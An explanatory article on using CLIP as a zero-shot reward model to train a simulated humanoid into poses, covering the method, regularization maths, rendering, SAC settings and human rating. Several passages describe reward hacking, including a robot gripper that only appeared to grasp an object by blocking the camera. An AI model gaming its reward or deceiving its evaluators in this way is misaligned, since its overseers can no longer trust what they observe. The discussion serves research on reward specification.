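# CLIP rewards for humanoid poses and their dependence on encoder size

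## What was tried and the ideas it rests on

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network trained on images and text together. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from a numerical score called the reward. A VLM-RM is a VLM used to compute that reward without further training. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023) coined the name in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* and tested the idea on a simulated humanoid robot. They wrote a sentence such as "a humanoid robot kneeling", rendered each moment of the simulation as a picture, and used CLIP, a VLM from OpenAI, to compute how well the picture matched the sentence. This match was the only reward, and nobody wrote code defining what kneeling is. The humanoid learned five of the eight poses they tried, including kneeling, the lotus position and the splits. When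 they compared four CLIP encoders on kneeling alone, only the largest produced a robot that knelt.

Juan Rocamonde, Victoriano Montesinos, Elvis Nava, Ethan Perez and David Lindner worked at FAR AI (an AI safety organisation), Vertebra, ETH Zurich and its AI Center, and the AI company Anthropic. FAR AI announced their work on October 18, 2023, and they published it at ICLR 2024, a major machine learning conference. They were partly interested in safety. In the announcement, *VLM-RM*, Lindner, Tan and colleagues (2023) describe the set-up as a toy model of schemes in which one pretrained model oversees another, and add that they would not rely on it alone to align a powerful system.

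### Reinforcement learning and the trouble with rewards

At each step of a reinforcement learning problem, the environment is in some state, which for a humanoid means the positions and velocities of its body parts. The agent takes an action (a set of forces at the joints), the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number called the reward. The agent chooses actions using a policy, π(a|s), which gives the probability of taking action a in state s. Here the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts its weights.

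One run from start to finish is an episode, or trajectory. Its return is the sum of its rewards, with later ones discounted:

g = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At 0.95, the value used in the humanoid runs, a reward twenty steps away counts about 36% as much as an immediate one. Training searches only for the policy with the highest expected return, so any gap between the reward and what the designer wanted affects the policy's behaviour. In the bad cases, which researchers call reward hacking, the policy collects high reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure.

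Kneeling shows how such gaps arise. A programmer can read the height of the body's centre of mass from the simulator, and rewarding height is a reasonable start for teaching a humanoid to stand up. Rewarding low height works poorly for kneeling, because a body flat on its back scores higher than a kneeling one. If the programmer adds a term for an upright torso, sitting also scores well. With another term for knees near the floor, some kinds of crawling may still score well. Each new term also needs a weight, and the only real way to test a weight is to run the training again. *RLZero* (2024), a later paper on controlling agents through language, argues that the root problem is that people often cannot foresee which behaviour a given reward function will make optimal.

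OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) calls a backflip "simple to judge but challenging to specify". It describes a reward for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, that took two hours to write by hand. This reward multiplied the speed of backward rotation by the sum of 1, 0.3 times height, 0.1 times a measure of joint effort and 0.05 times backward sliding. The robot did flip, though less elegantly than one that had learned from a person's judgements.

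Using a person's judgements directly as the reward is out of the question at this scale. One humanoid run in the 2023 work lasted 10 million steps, and someone scoring a step every second without sleep would need 116 days. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, got around this by training a second network to predict the judgements. A person watches two clips, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one. The network assigns a reward to every step, and the method assumes that the person's choice follows

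P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)),

where R₁ and R₂ are the predicted rewards summed over each clip. Fitting the network means adjusting it until these probabilities agree with the choices people made. The policy then trains on the predicted reward while new comparisons keep coming in.

Christiano and colleagues nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks, using 700 comparisons per task. Contractors typically took three to five seconds per comparison, and the experiments with human feedback, including those on Atari games, used between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. Teaching a backflip took 900 comparisons and less than an hour.

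Each new behaviour needs its own feedback, and the person giving it has to stay involved while training runs. Rocamonde and colleagues call this kind of feedback "very expensive", which seems a little strong for a single behaviour, since a backflip took someone an hour. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start, the learned reward covered only part of the task. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to very long rallies.

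Human judges can also be fooled. OpenAI describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its gripper between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. A reward that CLIP computes from a single rendered image, without a human judge, is vulnerable to the same trick.

Writing a sentence takes far less effort than making 900 comparisons. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) places language between the two usual sources of human supervision because it is less demanding to provide than full demonstrations of a task and more sample-efficient than preference rankings. But training from a sentence requires a way to connect it to what the robot is doing.

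### What CLIP learns from captions

CLIP connects photographs with text. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million images from the internet, each paired with its accompanying text. To cover a wide range of subjects, they compiled 500,000 search queries, starting with every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia. They then collected up to 20,000 image-text pairs per query, choosing pairs whose text contained the query.

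CLIP consists of two networks, an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into an embedding, a long list of numbers that can be thought of as an arrow in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Both encoders use the same space, so an image can be compared with a sentence by measuring the angle between their arrows. The cosine of that angle, called the cosine similarity, is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

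At first the arrows mean nothing, because both networks start from random weights. Each training step takes a batch of 32,768 image-text pairs and computes the similarity of every image with every text. That makes about 1.07 billion combinations, of which 32,768 are real pairs. For image i the loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

−log [ exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) ],

where sᵢⱼ is the similarity between image i and text j, and τ is a learned "temperature" that controls how much small differences in similarity matter. The loss shrinks as the image's own caption pulls ahead of the other 32,767. The same calculation runs in the other direction, with each caption choosing among all the images, and training minimises the average of the two. This is contrastive learning: the encoders learn which picture goes with which text by contrast with the wrong pairings.

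Training CLIP requires no manual labelling, and the trained model can sort images into categories it was never explicitly trained to recognise. Radford and colleagues embedded a sentence of the form "A photo of a …" for each category in ImageNet, a standard photo-recognition benchmark, and assigned each photo to the nearest sentence. The best CLIP model got 76.2% right, matching the original ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled examples. CLIP had used none of those examples. Using a model this way, on a task for which it had no training or examples, is called zero-shot.

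CLIP might be able to grade a pose because the web, the source of its training data, has plenty of captioned photographs of people kneeling, meditating and doing gymnastics. Captions also contain verbs, whereas ImageNet's labels are mostly nouns. Radford and colleagues suggested this as the reason zero-shot CLIP did well at recognising actions in video. On Kinetics-700, a collection of clips of human actions, it beat a classifier trained on ResNet-50's features by 14.5%. If CLIP's vector for "a humanoid robot kneeling" points in roughly the same direction as its vectors for pictures of kneeling bodies, the angle between the text's vector and the image's vector should shrink as a simulated body gets closer to kneeling.

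The same paper also reported weaknesses that could matter for judging poses. CLIP was weak at counting objects in synthetic scenes and at judging the distance to the nearest car, and posture is largely a matter of where body parts are relative to each other. It also did poorly on images unlike its training data. Radford and colleagues had hoped that a large enough dataset would cover everything, but they acknowledge that CLIP's results on a standard set of handwritten digits showed otherwise. Images of a rendered mannequin may be just as unlike web photographs as those digits are.

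CLIP's training objective may also be poorly suited to judging poses. In a batch of 32,768 web images, most of the incorrect matches for a caption about kneeling show something unrelated. A reward must rank thousands of images of the same figure in the same scene that differ only in the bend of a knee or the position of an arm. Contrastive training does not rule out learning such small differences, but it trains the encoders on them less than on larger ones.

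### The simulated body

MuJoCo is a physics simulator, widely used in robotics research, that calculates how jointed bodies move and what happens when they touch things. Its humanoid has a torso, two legs, each with a thigh, shin and foot, and two arms, each with an upper arm and forearm but no separately moving hand. According to the documentation for Gymnasium, the software library that includes the environment, an action is 17 numbers, the torques (twisting forces) at the joints, and an observation in the current version is 348 numbers. To make the humanoid kneel, the policy has to find a sequence of torque combinations that lowers the body without toppling it and then keeps it there.

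Rocamonde and colleagues describe the environment's standard task as standing up, with a built-in reward based on the height of the centre of mass. In Gymnasium's documentation, the goal is instead to walk forward as fast as possible without falling, and *Humanoid Standup* is a separate environment in which the body starts lying on the ground. The discrepancy matters little for the poses, since CLIP's score replaced whatever reward came with the simulator.

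### Earlier attempts

Researchers had used CLIP to score a robot's progress before 2023, but the results with text had been discouraging. In *Can Foundation Models Perform Zero-Shot Task Specification For Robot Manipulation?*, Cui, Niekum and colleagues (2022) tested it on a simulated robot arm in a kitchen, with tasks such as opening a microwave or turning a knob. They ranked recorded frames by similarity to a goal, given as an internet image or a sentence, and checked how many of the top 25 showed the task completed. In one version of the test, CLIP scored 60.7% with image goals but only 9.8% with text, below the 11.4% expected from picking frames at random. Text scored no higher than 10.8% in the three other versions. Cui and colleagues later trained policies successfully with a similarity score as the reward, but they specified the goals with internet images.

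The simplest reward in *Zero-Shot Reward Specification via Grounded Natural Language* (Mahmoudieh, Pathak and Darrell, 2022) was the dot product of CLIP's text and image features, which is nearly the reward that Rocamonde and colleagues used a year later. A policy trained on it balanced a double inverted pendulum (two linked rods standing on end) slightly better than one trained on the hand-written reward. The reward failed when a robot arm had to push one object close to another, stack blocks or place one block to the right of another. In one sequence of pictures, the score rose as a blue object approached a yellow one, then dropped when they were closest. Mahmoudieh and colleagues concluded that CLIP could identify the objects in a picture but not how they were arranged.

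To fix this, they used CLIP to locate each object in pictures of the robot's workspace, generated captions from the coordinates ("on top of", "to the right of") and fine-tuned the model on the captioned pictures. The new reward matched one with direct access to the objects' true positions on all three tasks. But this required building a dataset for that particular robot, which removes much of the appeal of specifying a reward by just writing a sentence.

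The formula was largely in place by 2022. Rocamonde and colleagues added a body that is much harder to control, goals about posture instead of the arrangement of objects, and larger encoders. Mahmoudieh and colleagues had used CLIP's ResNet-50 version, at least for locating objects, and that is the smallest of the four encoders in the 2023 comparison. Some of what looked like a limit of CLIP in 2022 may have been a limit of small CLIP models, but nobody has rerun the block-stacking tasks with a larger one.

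The later *RLZero* does not need a new reward for each task. A video model generates pictures of the described behaviour, and an agent already trained on unlabelled experience reproduces it. *Reward-Zero* (2026) still builds rewards from language embeddings. The open problems it lists for language-based rewards include descriptions that don't match what the agent observes and the need for checks against reward hacking.

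### The two claims

Rocamonde and colleagues make one claim about poses and one about encoders. The first is that a single plain sentence is enough to teach a humanoid complex poses without changing CLIP. They report success on five of eight poses, using the first prompt they tried for each. They attribute the three failures to limits of the CLIP model or, for standing on one leg, possibly to the simulated body's round feet. The strength of the claim depends on who judged whether a pose had been learned, and by what standard.

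The second claim is that larger encoders make better rewards, and that the humanoid could learn the poses "only … with the largest publicly available CLIP model". This wording covers four poses (raised arms, the lotus position, the splits and kneeling), but the experiment compared encoder sizes only on kneeling. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge this in the announcement, explaining that human evaluation was too expensive to repeat the comparison on other tasks and that they would expect similar results. The paper's forecast that future VLMs will become more and more useful as reward models is based on the same comparison.

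## Turning a sentence and a picture into a reward

The reward comes from one short calculation. Call the humanoid's current state s and the picture that the renderer makes of it ψ(s). Call the sentence l. This is the goal prompt, for example "a humanoid robot kneeling". Rocamonde and colleagues define the reward as

R(s) = T(l) · I(ψ(s)) / ( ‖T(l)‖ ‖I(ψ(s))‖ ).

T is CLIP's text encoder and I is its image encoder. The dot means multiplying the two embeddings entry by entry and adding the products. The double bars stand for an embedding's length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Dividing by both lengths gives the cosine similarity, so the reward lies between −1 and 1.

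The sentence does not change during training, so the program encodes it once. Each new frame needs one pass through the image encoder and one dot product. Joint angles, speeds and contact forces affect the reward only through changes in the picture.

Even a perfect picture of a kneeling robot would score well below 1, because CLIP's image and text embeddings sit in completely separate regions of their shared space (*Mind the Gap*, 2022). This "modality gap" exists even before training, because each encoder, with its random weights, maps its inputs into a different narrow cone. Training does not close the gap. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) found in an experiment that pushing the two groups of embeddings together made the contrastive loss worse, at least at low temperatures.

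The gap is less of a problem for reinforcement learning than it sounds, because adding a constant to the reward of every frame doesn't change the best policy if every episode has the same length. The reward only has to be higher for kneeling frames than for other frames, by more than it varies with irrelevant changes in the picture.

A group at Google DeepMind dealt with the arbitrary scale in another way. Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, compared each frame with the wanted goal and with a list of other goals, and turned the similarities into a probability:

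p = exp(s·g/τ) / Σ exp(s·g′/τ).

Here s is the frame's embedding, g is the goal's, the sum runs over all the goals g′ on the list, and τ is a temperature. The agent gets a reward of 1 if p exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. This requires a sensible list of alternatives, and it gives no partial credit. With the plain cosine, a humanoid that has lowered itself halfway may score a little higher than one standing upright, so the agent can learn from partial progress.

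### The eight prompts

Rocamonde and colleagues wrote one goal prompt for each pose.

| Pose | Goal prompt |
|---|---|
| Kneeling | "a humanoid robot kneeling" |
| Lotus position | "a humanoid robot seated down, meditating in the lotus position" |
| Standing up | "a humanoid robot standing up" |
| Arms raised | "a humanoid robot standing up, with both arms raised" |
| Splits | "a humanoid robot practicing gymnastics, doing the side splits" |
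| Hands on hips | "a humanoid robot standing up with hands on hips" |
| Arms crossed | "a humanoid robot standing up, with its arms crossed" |
| Standing on one leg | "a humanoid robot standing up on one leg" |

Two of the prompts add context: "meditating" for the lotus position and "practicing gymnastics" for the splits. These words don't specify where the limbs go, but words like these tend to appear in captions of people in those poses. They might also pull the sentence's embedding towards things the simulation never shows, such as gym mats, but that would probably lower every frame's score by a similar amount and do little harm. Rocamonde and colleagues report no runs without the extra words, so it is unclear whether either pose needed them.

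These were the first prompts they tried rather than the best of many, so the five successes are more convincing. They also tried other wordings for the three poses that fell short, without much improvement.

The humanoid experiments used only one wording per pose, so they can't show how sensitive the reward is to phrasing. Baumli and colleagues found that phrasing can matter a lot when they tested four prompt templates for training agents to open apps on an emulated Android phone. Templates that described the finished state, such as "Screenshot of [TASK] on Android", worked better than commands such as "Open [TASK]". They suspect this is because CLIP learned from captions, which usually describe what is in a picture. All eight humanoid prompts are also descriptions, such as "a humanoid robot kneeling".

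### Goal-baseline regularization

The embedding of a frame reflects the whole picture, including the floor, the background and the robot's colouring. Some of this changes as the robot moves. For instance, a robot lying down covers a different part of the floor from one standing up, so the cosine similarity may rise or fall for reasons that have little to do with kneeling.

Rocamonde and colleagues propose an optional correction, goal-baseline regularization, which uses a second sentence. This baseline prompt describes the scene without the goal, and for all eight poses it was "a humanoid robot". Let g, b and s be the embeddings of the goal prompt, the baseline prompt and the frame, each scaled to length 1. The new reward is

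R(s) = 1 − ½ ‖α·proj(s) + (1 − α)·s − g‖².

The term proj(s) is the projection of s onto the line through b and g, which is the point on that line closest to s. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the correction by mixing the original embedding with its projection. The reward is 1 minus half the squared distance from this mixture to the goal.

At α = 0 the projection drops out, and the formula becomes the plain cosine again. Since s and g both have length 1,

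‖s − g‖² = ‖s‖² + ‖g‖² − 2 s·g = 2 − 2 s·g,

and so R = 1 − ½(2 − 2 s·g) = s·g.

For other values of α, it helps to split the distance between s and g into a part along the line and a part at right angles to it. By Pythagoras' theorem,

R(s) = 1 − ½ ‖proj(s) − g‖² − ½ (1 − α)² ‖s − proj(s)‖².

Changing α does not affect the penalty for being in the wrong place along the line. The penalty for being off the line shrinks to a quarter of its full value at α = 0.5 and disappears at α = 1. Because of the modality gap, any frame's embedding is likely to lie far from a line through the embeddings of two sentences. Most of that distance may be the same for all frames and therefore harmless. The correction helps when the distance varies between frames for reasons unrelated to the pose.

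### An invented example

Real CLIP embeddings have hundreds of entries, but three made-up entries are enough to show the effect. The goal prompt has the embedding g = (0.8, 0.6, 0), and the baseline prompt has b = (1, 0, 0). The third entry represents visual clutter. One frame shows the goal pose in a cluttered picture and has the embedding (0.36, 0.48, 0.8). Another shows a neutral pose in a clean picture and has the same embedding as the baseline prompt, (1, 0, 0). All four vectors have length 1.

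With the plain cosine, the goal pose scores 0.8 × 0.36 + 0.6 × 0.48 = 0.576, and the neutral pose scores 0.8. A policy trained on this reward would learn to stand in the neutral pose in front of a clean background.

To apply the correction, first find where the cluttered frame falls along the line. If b is at position 0 and g at position 1, the position of any frame is

t = ½ + (s·g − s·b) / ‖g − b‖².

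For the cluttered frame, this is ½ + (0.576 − 0.36)/0.4 = 1.04, just past the goal, so its projection is (0.792, 0.624, 0). At α = 0.5, the mixture of frame and projection is (0.576, 0.552, 0.4). Its squared distance from g is about 0.212, so the reward is 1 − 0.212/2 = 0.894. The neutral frame lies on the line, at b, so its reward is 0.8 for every α.

| α | Goal pose, cluttered picture | Neutral pose, clean picture |
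|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.576 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.894 | 0.8 |
| 1 | about 1.0 | 0.8 |

The two frames swap order at an α of about 0.31. Full projection looks best in this example only because the third entry was defined as clutter. Suppose that entry instead stood for something that matters, such as whether the body is still recognisable as a humanoid. A third frame, (0, 0.33, 0.94), resembles neither prompt, with a cosine of 0.2 to the goal prompt and 0 to the baseline prompt. Its position along the line is still ½ + 0.2/0.4 = 1, exactly at the goal, so at α = 1 it earns the full reward of 1, slightly more than the frame that shows the goal pose.

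This can happen because, in the formula for t, setting α = 1 makes the reward depend only on the difference between the frame's similarities to the two prompts. A frame that matches both badly can therefore score as well as one that matches both closely. Rocamonde and colleagues warn more generally that the direction from baseline to goal may not capture all the relevant information. They therefore treat α as a setting to tune, and found that most intermediate values worked better than 0 or 1.

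Even so, their main results on the eight poses used α = 0, so the five successes came from the plain cosine similarity, without the baseline prompt. In separate tests, regularization helped small encoders more than large ones, but the poses that had failed still failed.

Cui and colleagues had already measured change from a starting point in 2022, using "delta features". They subtracted the embedding of the robot's first frame from that of the current frame, subtracted the embedding of a description of the start from that of a description of the goal, and compared the two differences. Each subtraction involves only images or only text, so a constant offset between image and text embeddings cancels out. For goals given in words, delta features with straight-line distance worked best among the options they compared. Goal-baseline regularization needs one sentence in addition to the goal description,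 but no starting picture.

*VLM-RL* (2024), a later paper on driving, uses the second prompt to describe a situation to avoid instead of a neutral scene. It pairs "the road is clear with no car accidents" with "two cars have collided with each other on the road". Its language reward is half the similarity to the first sentence minus half the similarity to the second, so, as with full projection, only the difference between the two similarities counts. The method limits this reward to between −0.03 and 0, then rescales it to run from 0 to 1. The usable range is therefore only 0.03 wide. *VLM-RL* also combines the result with measurements of the car's speed and its position and angle in the lane, whereas the humanoid's reward came from CLIP alone.

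### A pose but not a movement

With or without the baseline prompt, the reward at each step depends on a single frame. A humanoid holding a kneeling pose and one falling through it can look the same in that frame, so both get the same reward. The humanoid learns to hold the pose because the return is the sum of rewards over the whole episode, and a humanoid that stays on its knees receives the high reward at every step instead of once or twice.

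A CLIP reward works only for goals that a single picture can show. "Standing up" can mean either the act of rising or the state of being upright, and the reward can capture only the second. Rocamonde and colleagues limited their experiments to tasks in which each state either meets the goal or doesn't.

Running is a harder case. One frame of a running stride matches the word "running" best, and the policy gets the most reward by staying as close to that frame as it can. A real stride has to pass through lower-scoring frames, so running gets less reward than staying near the best one.

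*MVR* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of adding a CLIP image reward to tasks from HumanoidBench, a set of simulated humanoid tasks with a maximum score of 1,000. An agent trained on the running task's own reward, which is based on forward speed, scored about 648. Adding the CLIP reward reduced the score to 15. It improved the scores for standing and two balancing tasks, as expected if image rewards suit held postures. But it made the scores for two sitting tasks much worse, so the difference between postures and movements does not fully explain the results. The experiment is not an exact test of the 2023 reward, because it used the second-largest of the four encoders from the kneeling comparison and always combined the CLIP reward with the task's own.

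Rocamonde and colleagues suggested encoding videos instead of single images. Averaging CLIP's embeddings over a video's frames is not enough, because the average is the same whatever order the frames come in. Wybitul, Gunter and colleagues tested this averaging in *ViSTa Dataset* (2024), using videos that contained the same actions in different orders. In one video, someone puts a fork in a sink, turns on the water and picks the fork up again. In another, the same steps appear in a different order. CLIP and ViCLIP, a smaller model that takes in video directly, both did barely better than always guessing the most common answer, although ViCLIP used only eight frames from each clip.

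A video encoder can still help with a repetitive movement. Luo and colleagues trained an agent using both the reward for forward speed and ViCLIP's scores for 64-frame clips filmed from several angles. The agent reached about 749 on the running task, above the benchmark's success threshold of 700, compared with 648 using the speed reward alone.

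## Rendering the humanoid and training it

CLIP's score depends only on the picture, so the way the simulator draws the robot can determine whether training works. Rocamonde and colleagues gave the robot and background in the standard MuJoCo scene more realistic colours. They also replaced the standard camera, which follows the robot to keep it on the screen, according to *Humanoid*, the Farama Foundation's Gymnasium page for this environment. Their camera stays in a fixed position, pointing at the robot and angled slightly down. They made this change because, they explain, the moving camera can make some poses impossible to evaluate.

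They trained the robot to kneel in three versions of the scene to measure the effect of each change. The success rate is the share of episodes in which a human rater judged that the robot knelt for at least half the time.

| Colours | Camera | Success at kneeling |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 36% |
| Realistic | Original | 91% |
| Realistic | Fixed, angled down | 100% |

With the same prompt, new colours alone raised success by 55 percentage points, and the new camera added another nine. Rocamonde and colleagues did not try the new camera with the old colours, so its effect there is unknown. They also don't give the number of seeds (independent training runs) behind each row, and a nine-point gap between two runs could be luck. The camera probably matters more for poses such as crossed arms, where the body can hide the part that defines the pose.

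They attribute this to CLIP's embeddings being more reliable for renderings that look like its training images. They had seen the same effect in MountainCar, a standard task in which a car must climb a steep hill. With the default graphics, the reward peaked in roughly the right place but had a poor shape elsewhere, and training failed. After they added textures to the car and the mountain, the trained car succeeded every time at most strengths of goal-baseline regularization.

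Realism is a plausible explanation, though other things changed too. The textures made the MountainCar picture look more like its goal prompt, "a car at the peak of the mountain, next to the yellow flag". New colours on the humanoid may have made its limbs easier to tell apart from the floor. An unrealistic scene with strong contrast would help separate these explanations, but Rocamonde and colleagues did not test one. Recolouring a scene is much easier than switching to a larger encoder, so it makes sense to try it first.

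### Where an episode starts and when it ends

Rocamonde and colleagues say they used Humanoid-v4, but their description of its standard task fits *Humanoid Standup* better. The most likely explanation is that they did use Humanoid-v4 and described the task wrongly. In Humanoid-v4, the robot starts upright, with its torso at a height of 1.4 metres.

The starting position matters most for the "standing up" task. The robot starts on its feet, so it only has to avoid falling over, which is much easier than getting up from the floor.

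The two environments also differ in when an episode ends. *Humanoid Standup* never stops early, according to Gymnasium. By default, *Humanoid* stops as soon as the torso leaves a "healthy" range of heights, which the Farama Foundation gives as 1.0 to 2.0 metres for the current version. A robot in the lotus position has its torso well below one metre, so the default setting would end the episode before the robot finished sitting down.

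Early termination would also distort the reward. If CLIP's scores are positive, each extra step adds to the return, so the policy could gain by staying upright whatever pose the sentence described. Rocamonde and colleagues describe this problem in CartPole, where a cart must balance a pole and the episode normally ends when the pole drops. A policy would learn to balance the pole from any positive reward, even one unrelated to the pole. They removed early termination from CartPole and MountainCar.

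They don't mention doing so for the humanoid, and the two changes they list for that environment are the colours and the camera. But they almost certainly turned early termination off or widened the range. They report episodes of 100 steps, and the robot held the pose for at least half the steps in every rated episode of the lotus position and the splits. In a reply on the LessWrong forum's copy of the announcement, *VLM-RM: Specifying Rewards with Natural Language*, someone apparently from the team also says that the CLIP reward typically drops at the end of an episode if the robot falls down. The episode has to continue after the fall for that drop to appear.

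### The training loop

Rocamonde and colleagues give the procedure in pseudocode. With the humanoid's settings filled in, it runs as follows.

1. The program encodes the goal prompt and keeps the embedding for the whole run.
2. The policy takes in the robot's state (376 numbers in Humanoid-v4) and outputs 17 torques. The simulator moves forward one step.
3. The program stores the old state, the action and the new state in a temporary buffer. This record has no reward yet.
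4. Once 3,200 records have built up, the program renders a frame for each one and passes the frames through CLIP's image encoder in a batch. The cosine similarity between each frame and the goal prompt becomes that record's reward.
5. The program moves the records, now with rewards, into the replay buffer, which is a store of past experience.
6. The learning algorithm draws random records from the replay buffer and uses them to update the policy. The cycle then returns to step 2.

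CLIP receives the rendered images, and the policy receives numerical state from the simulator. The policy therefore doesn't have to learn to recognise its own body in an image, which makes control easier. Failures are also easier to diagnose, because if the robot never kneels, the cause must be a bad reward or a control problem rather than the policy's vision. A physical robot would need sensors to supply the same information.

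Rewards can arrive late because the learning algorithm is "off-policy", meaning that it can learn from actions chosen by an earlier version of the policy. An algorithm that learned only from fresh experience would have to wait for CLIP's rewards before each update.

### Soft actor-critic

The training algorithm is soft actor-critic (SAC), which suits continuous actions such as torques. The actor is the policy, and the critic is a separate network that estimates Q(s, a), the expected discounted reward from taking action a in state s and then following the policy.

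The critic is needed because a frame's score gives no information about which earlier action deserves the credit. Bending the knees might not raise the score until ten steps later, when the shins reach the floor. The critic learns to anticipate that rise. For each record it draws from the replay buffer, SAC computes a target,

target = r + γ [ Q(s′, a′) − η log π(a′|s′) ],

and moves Q(s, a) a little way towards it. Here r is the CLIP reward, γ is the discount factor, s′ is the new state and a′ is an action that the current policy would choose there. The target combines one real reward with an estimate of everything after it. As training repeats this calculation, a high score for kneeling raises the estimates for the states just before it, then for the states before those. SAC then adjusts the actor to favour actions with high estimates.

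SAC keeps this process stable in two ways. It trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates, because a single critic tends to overestimate. It also computes targets from a slowly updated copy of the critics. In the humanoid runs, each update moved this copy 0.5% of the way towards the current critics.

The "soft" part is the term −η log π(a′|s′), which is larger for actions the policy was unlikely to choose. The average of −log π is the policy's entropy, so on average the term rewards randomness. CleanRL's *Soft Actor-Critic (SAC)*, a guide to implementing the algorithm, explains that high entropy helps the policy explore and find more than one good solution. Suppose the robot has learned to squat, which might look a little like kneeling. If its actions have become almost fixed, it may never discover that dropping to its knees scores higher.

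The coefficient η sets the size of this bonus relative to the reward. Rocamonde and colleagues built on the SAC implementation in Stable-Baselines3, an open-source library. A comment in its source code describes the coefficient as equivalent to the inverse of the reward's scale, so halving all the rewards has the same effect as doubling η. CLIP's scores may differ by only a few hundredths between a good pose and a bad one, so with a coefficient chosen for larger rewards, the bonus could outweigh that difference. By default, the library adjusts η automatically during training. Rocamonde and colleagues fixed it at 0.1 for MountainCar but list no value for the humanoid, so they probably kept the default there.

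### The settings and what they imply

Each humanoid run lasted 10 million steps, split into 100,000 episodes of 100 steps. The environment usually allows up to 1,000 steps per episode. At its default speed of 0.015 seconds per step, an episode lasts 1.5 seconds, so a robot that "holds" a pose in these experiments does so for about a second. A full run covers about 42 hours of simulated movement.

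Several settings differ from the library's defaults.

| Setting | Humanoid runs | Library default |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Learning rate | 0.0006 | 0.0003 |
| Steps before learning starts | 50,000 | 100 |
| Updates | 100 after every 100 steps | 1 after every step |

The discount factor probably has the most visible effect. At 0.95, a reward one second (67 steps) away counts about 3% as much as an immediate one, compared with 51% at the default of 0.99. The lower value favours getting into the pose quickly and gives little weight to a fall a second later.

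The robots tended to fall. A LessWrong reader noticed that they usually fell after reaching the pose, and asked whether the reward applied only at a particular moment. The reply was that it applied at every step and that a policy that held the pose would have earned more, so the problem was the optimisation, not CLIP's scores. That seems right for the undiscounted total, but the low discount factor may have made the optimisation harder by giving later rewards less weight. The team also tried starting with short episodes and lengthening them. This reduced the falls, but they left it out of the final experiments because they wanted to show that the reward worked with off-the-shelf algorithms.

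Rocamonde and colleagues chose the settings in preliminary experiments on kneeling and then used them for all eight poses, which gave kneeling a small advantage over the other seven. They also tried other settings for the three poses that fell short, without major improvement.

The researchers saved a copy of the policy every 128,000 steps, giving 78 copies per run, and evaluated the one with the highest training reward. CLIP's scores, rather than a person looking through videos, therefore determined which copy the human rater would see. This selection method is fair and reasonably demanding, because it would tend to pick any copies that had found a way to get high scores without doing the pose.

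### The cost of scoring every frame

A hand-written reward for standing needs only a few arithmetic operations on numbers the simulator has already computed, and no rendered image. A CLIP reward needs a rendered frame and a pass through the image encoder at each of the 10 million steps. CLIP's weights stay fixed, so the program can skip the more demanding calculations that training a network requires. But for similar encoders, the computation per pass still grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

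At a hypothetical speed of 1,000 frames per second, a small encoder would score a full run in just under three hours. An encoder ten times slower would need about 28 hours. Training eight poses with four seeds each requires scoring 320 million frames, close to the 400 million images in the original CLIP's training set.

Rocamonde and colleagues ran the physics simulation on CPUs and the SAC updates on one NVIDIA RTX A6000 GPU. They spread the rendering and CLIP calculations over four GPUs of the same model. A GPU processes many images together much more efficiently than one at a time, so large batches help. If divided evenly, a batch of 3,200 frames gives each GPU 800. According to the paper's list of contributions, Montesinos made the rendering and training run in parallel so that the team could use larger CLIP models.

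Scoring only some of the frames would reduce computation, but it would give the critic fewer rewards to learn from. Another option is to avoid using images during training. *GROVE* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does this with a small network that maps a body's pose directly to CLIP-style features.

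## Judging which poses were learned

The robot was trained to raise its CLIP score, so a high score cannot show that it learned to kneel, and a person had to watch it. Rocamonde and colleagues trained four seeds for each pose and saved 78 copies per run, which gave them 312 policies to choose from. They took the copy with the highest CLIP reward and recorded 100 episodes from it. One rater sorted the episodes into five buckets by whether the robot did the pose correctly for 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 of the 100 steps. An episode counted as a success if the robot held the pose for about half of it.

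The rater worked from a written criterion for each pose.

| Pose | What the rater had to see | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Kneeling | Both knees touching the floor, without losing balance or kneeling in the air | 100% |
| Lotus position | Seated, with both knees on the floor and facing outwards, and the feet facing inwards | 100% |
| Standing up | Standing without falling | 100% |
| Arms raised | Standing with both arms raised | 100% |
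| Splits | On the floor in the side splits, with the legs stretched out on the floor | 100% |
| Hands on hips | Standing with both hands on the base of the hips, not on the chest | 64% |
| Arms crossed | Standing with the arms crossed (hands that only touch don't count) | 0% |
| Standing on one leg | Standing with only one leg touching the floor, without losing balance | 0% |

Some of these criteria are looser than others. The kneeling criterion doesn't mention the torso, so a robot on its hands and knees would meet it as written. Ordinary cross-legged sitting would probably meet the lotus criterion, although in yoga's lotus position each foot rests on the opposite thigh. The criterion for crossed arms is stricter and explicitly excludes a near miss.

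Rocamonde and colleagues don't say when they wrote the criteria. The exclusions of hands on the chest and kneeling in the air seem to be responses to what a robot had already done. Both make the test harder to pass, so they probably didn't inflate the results.

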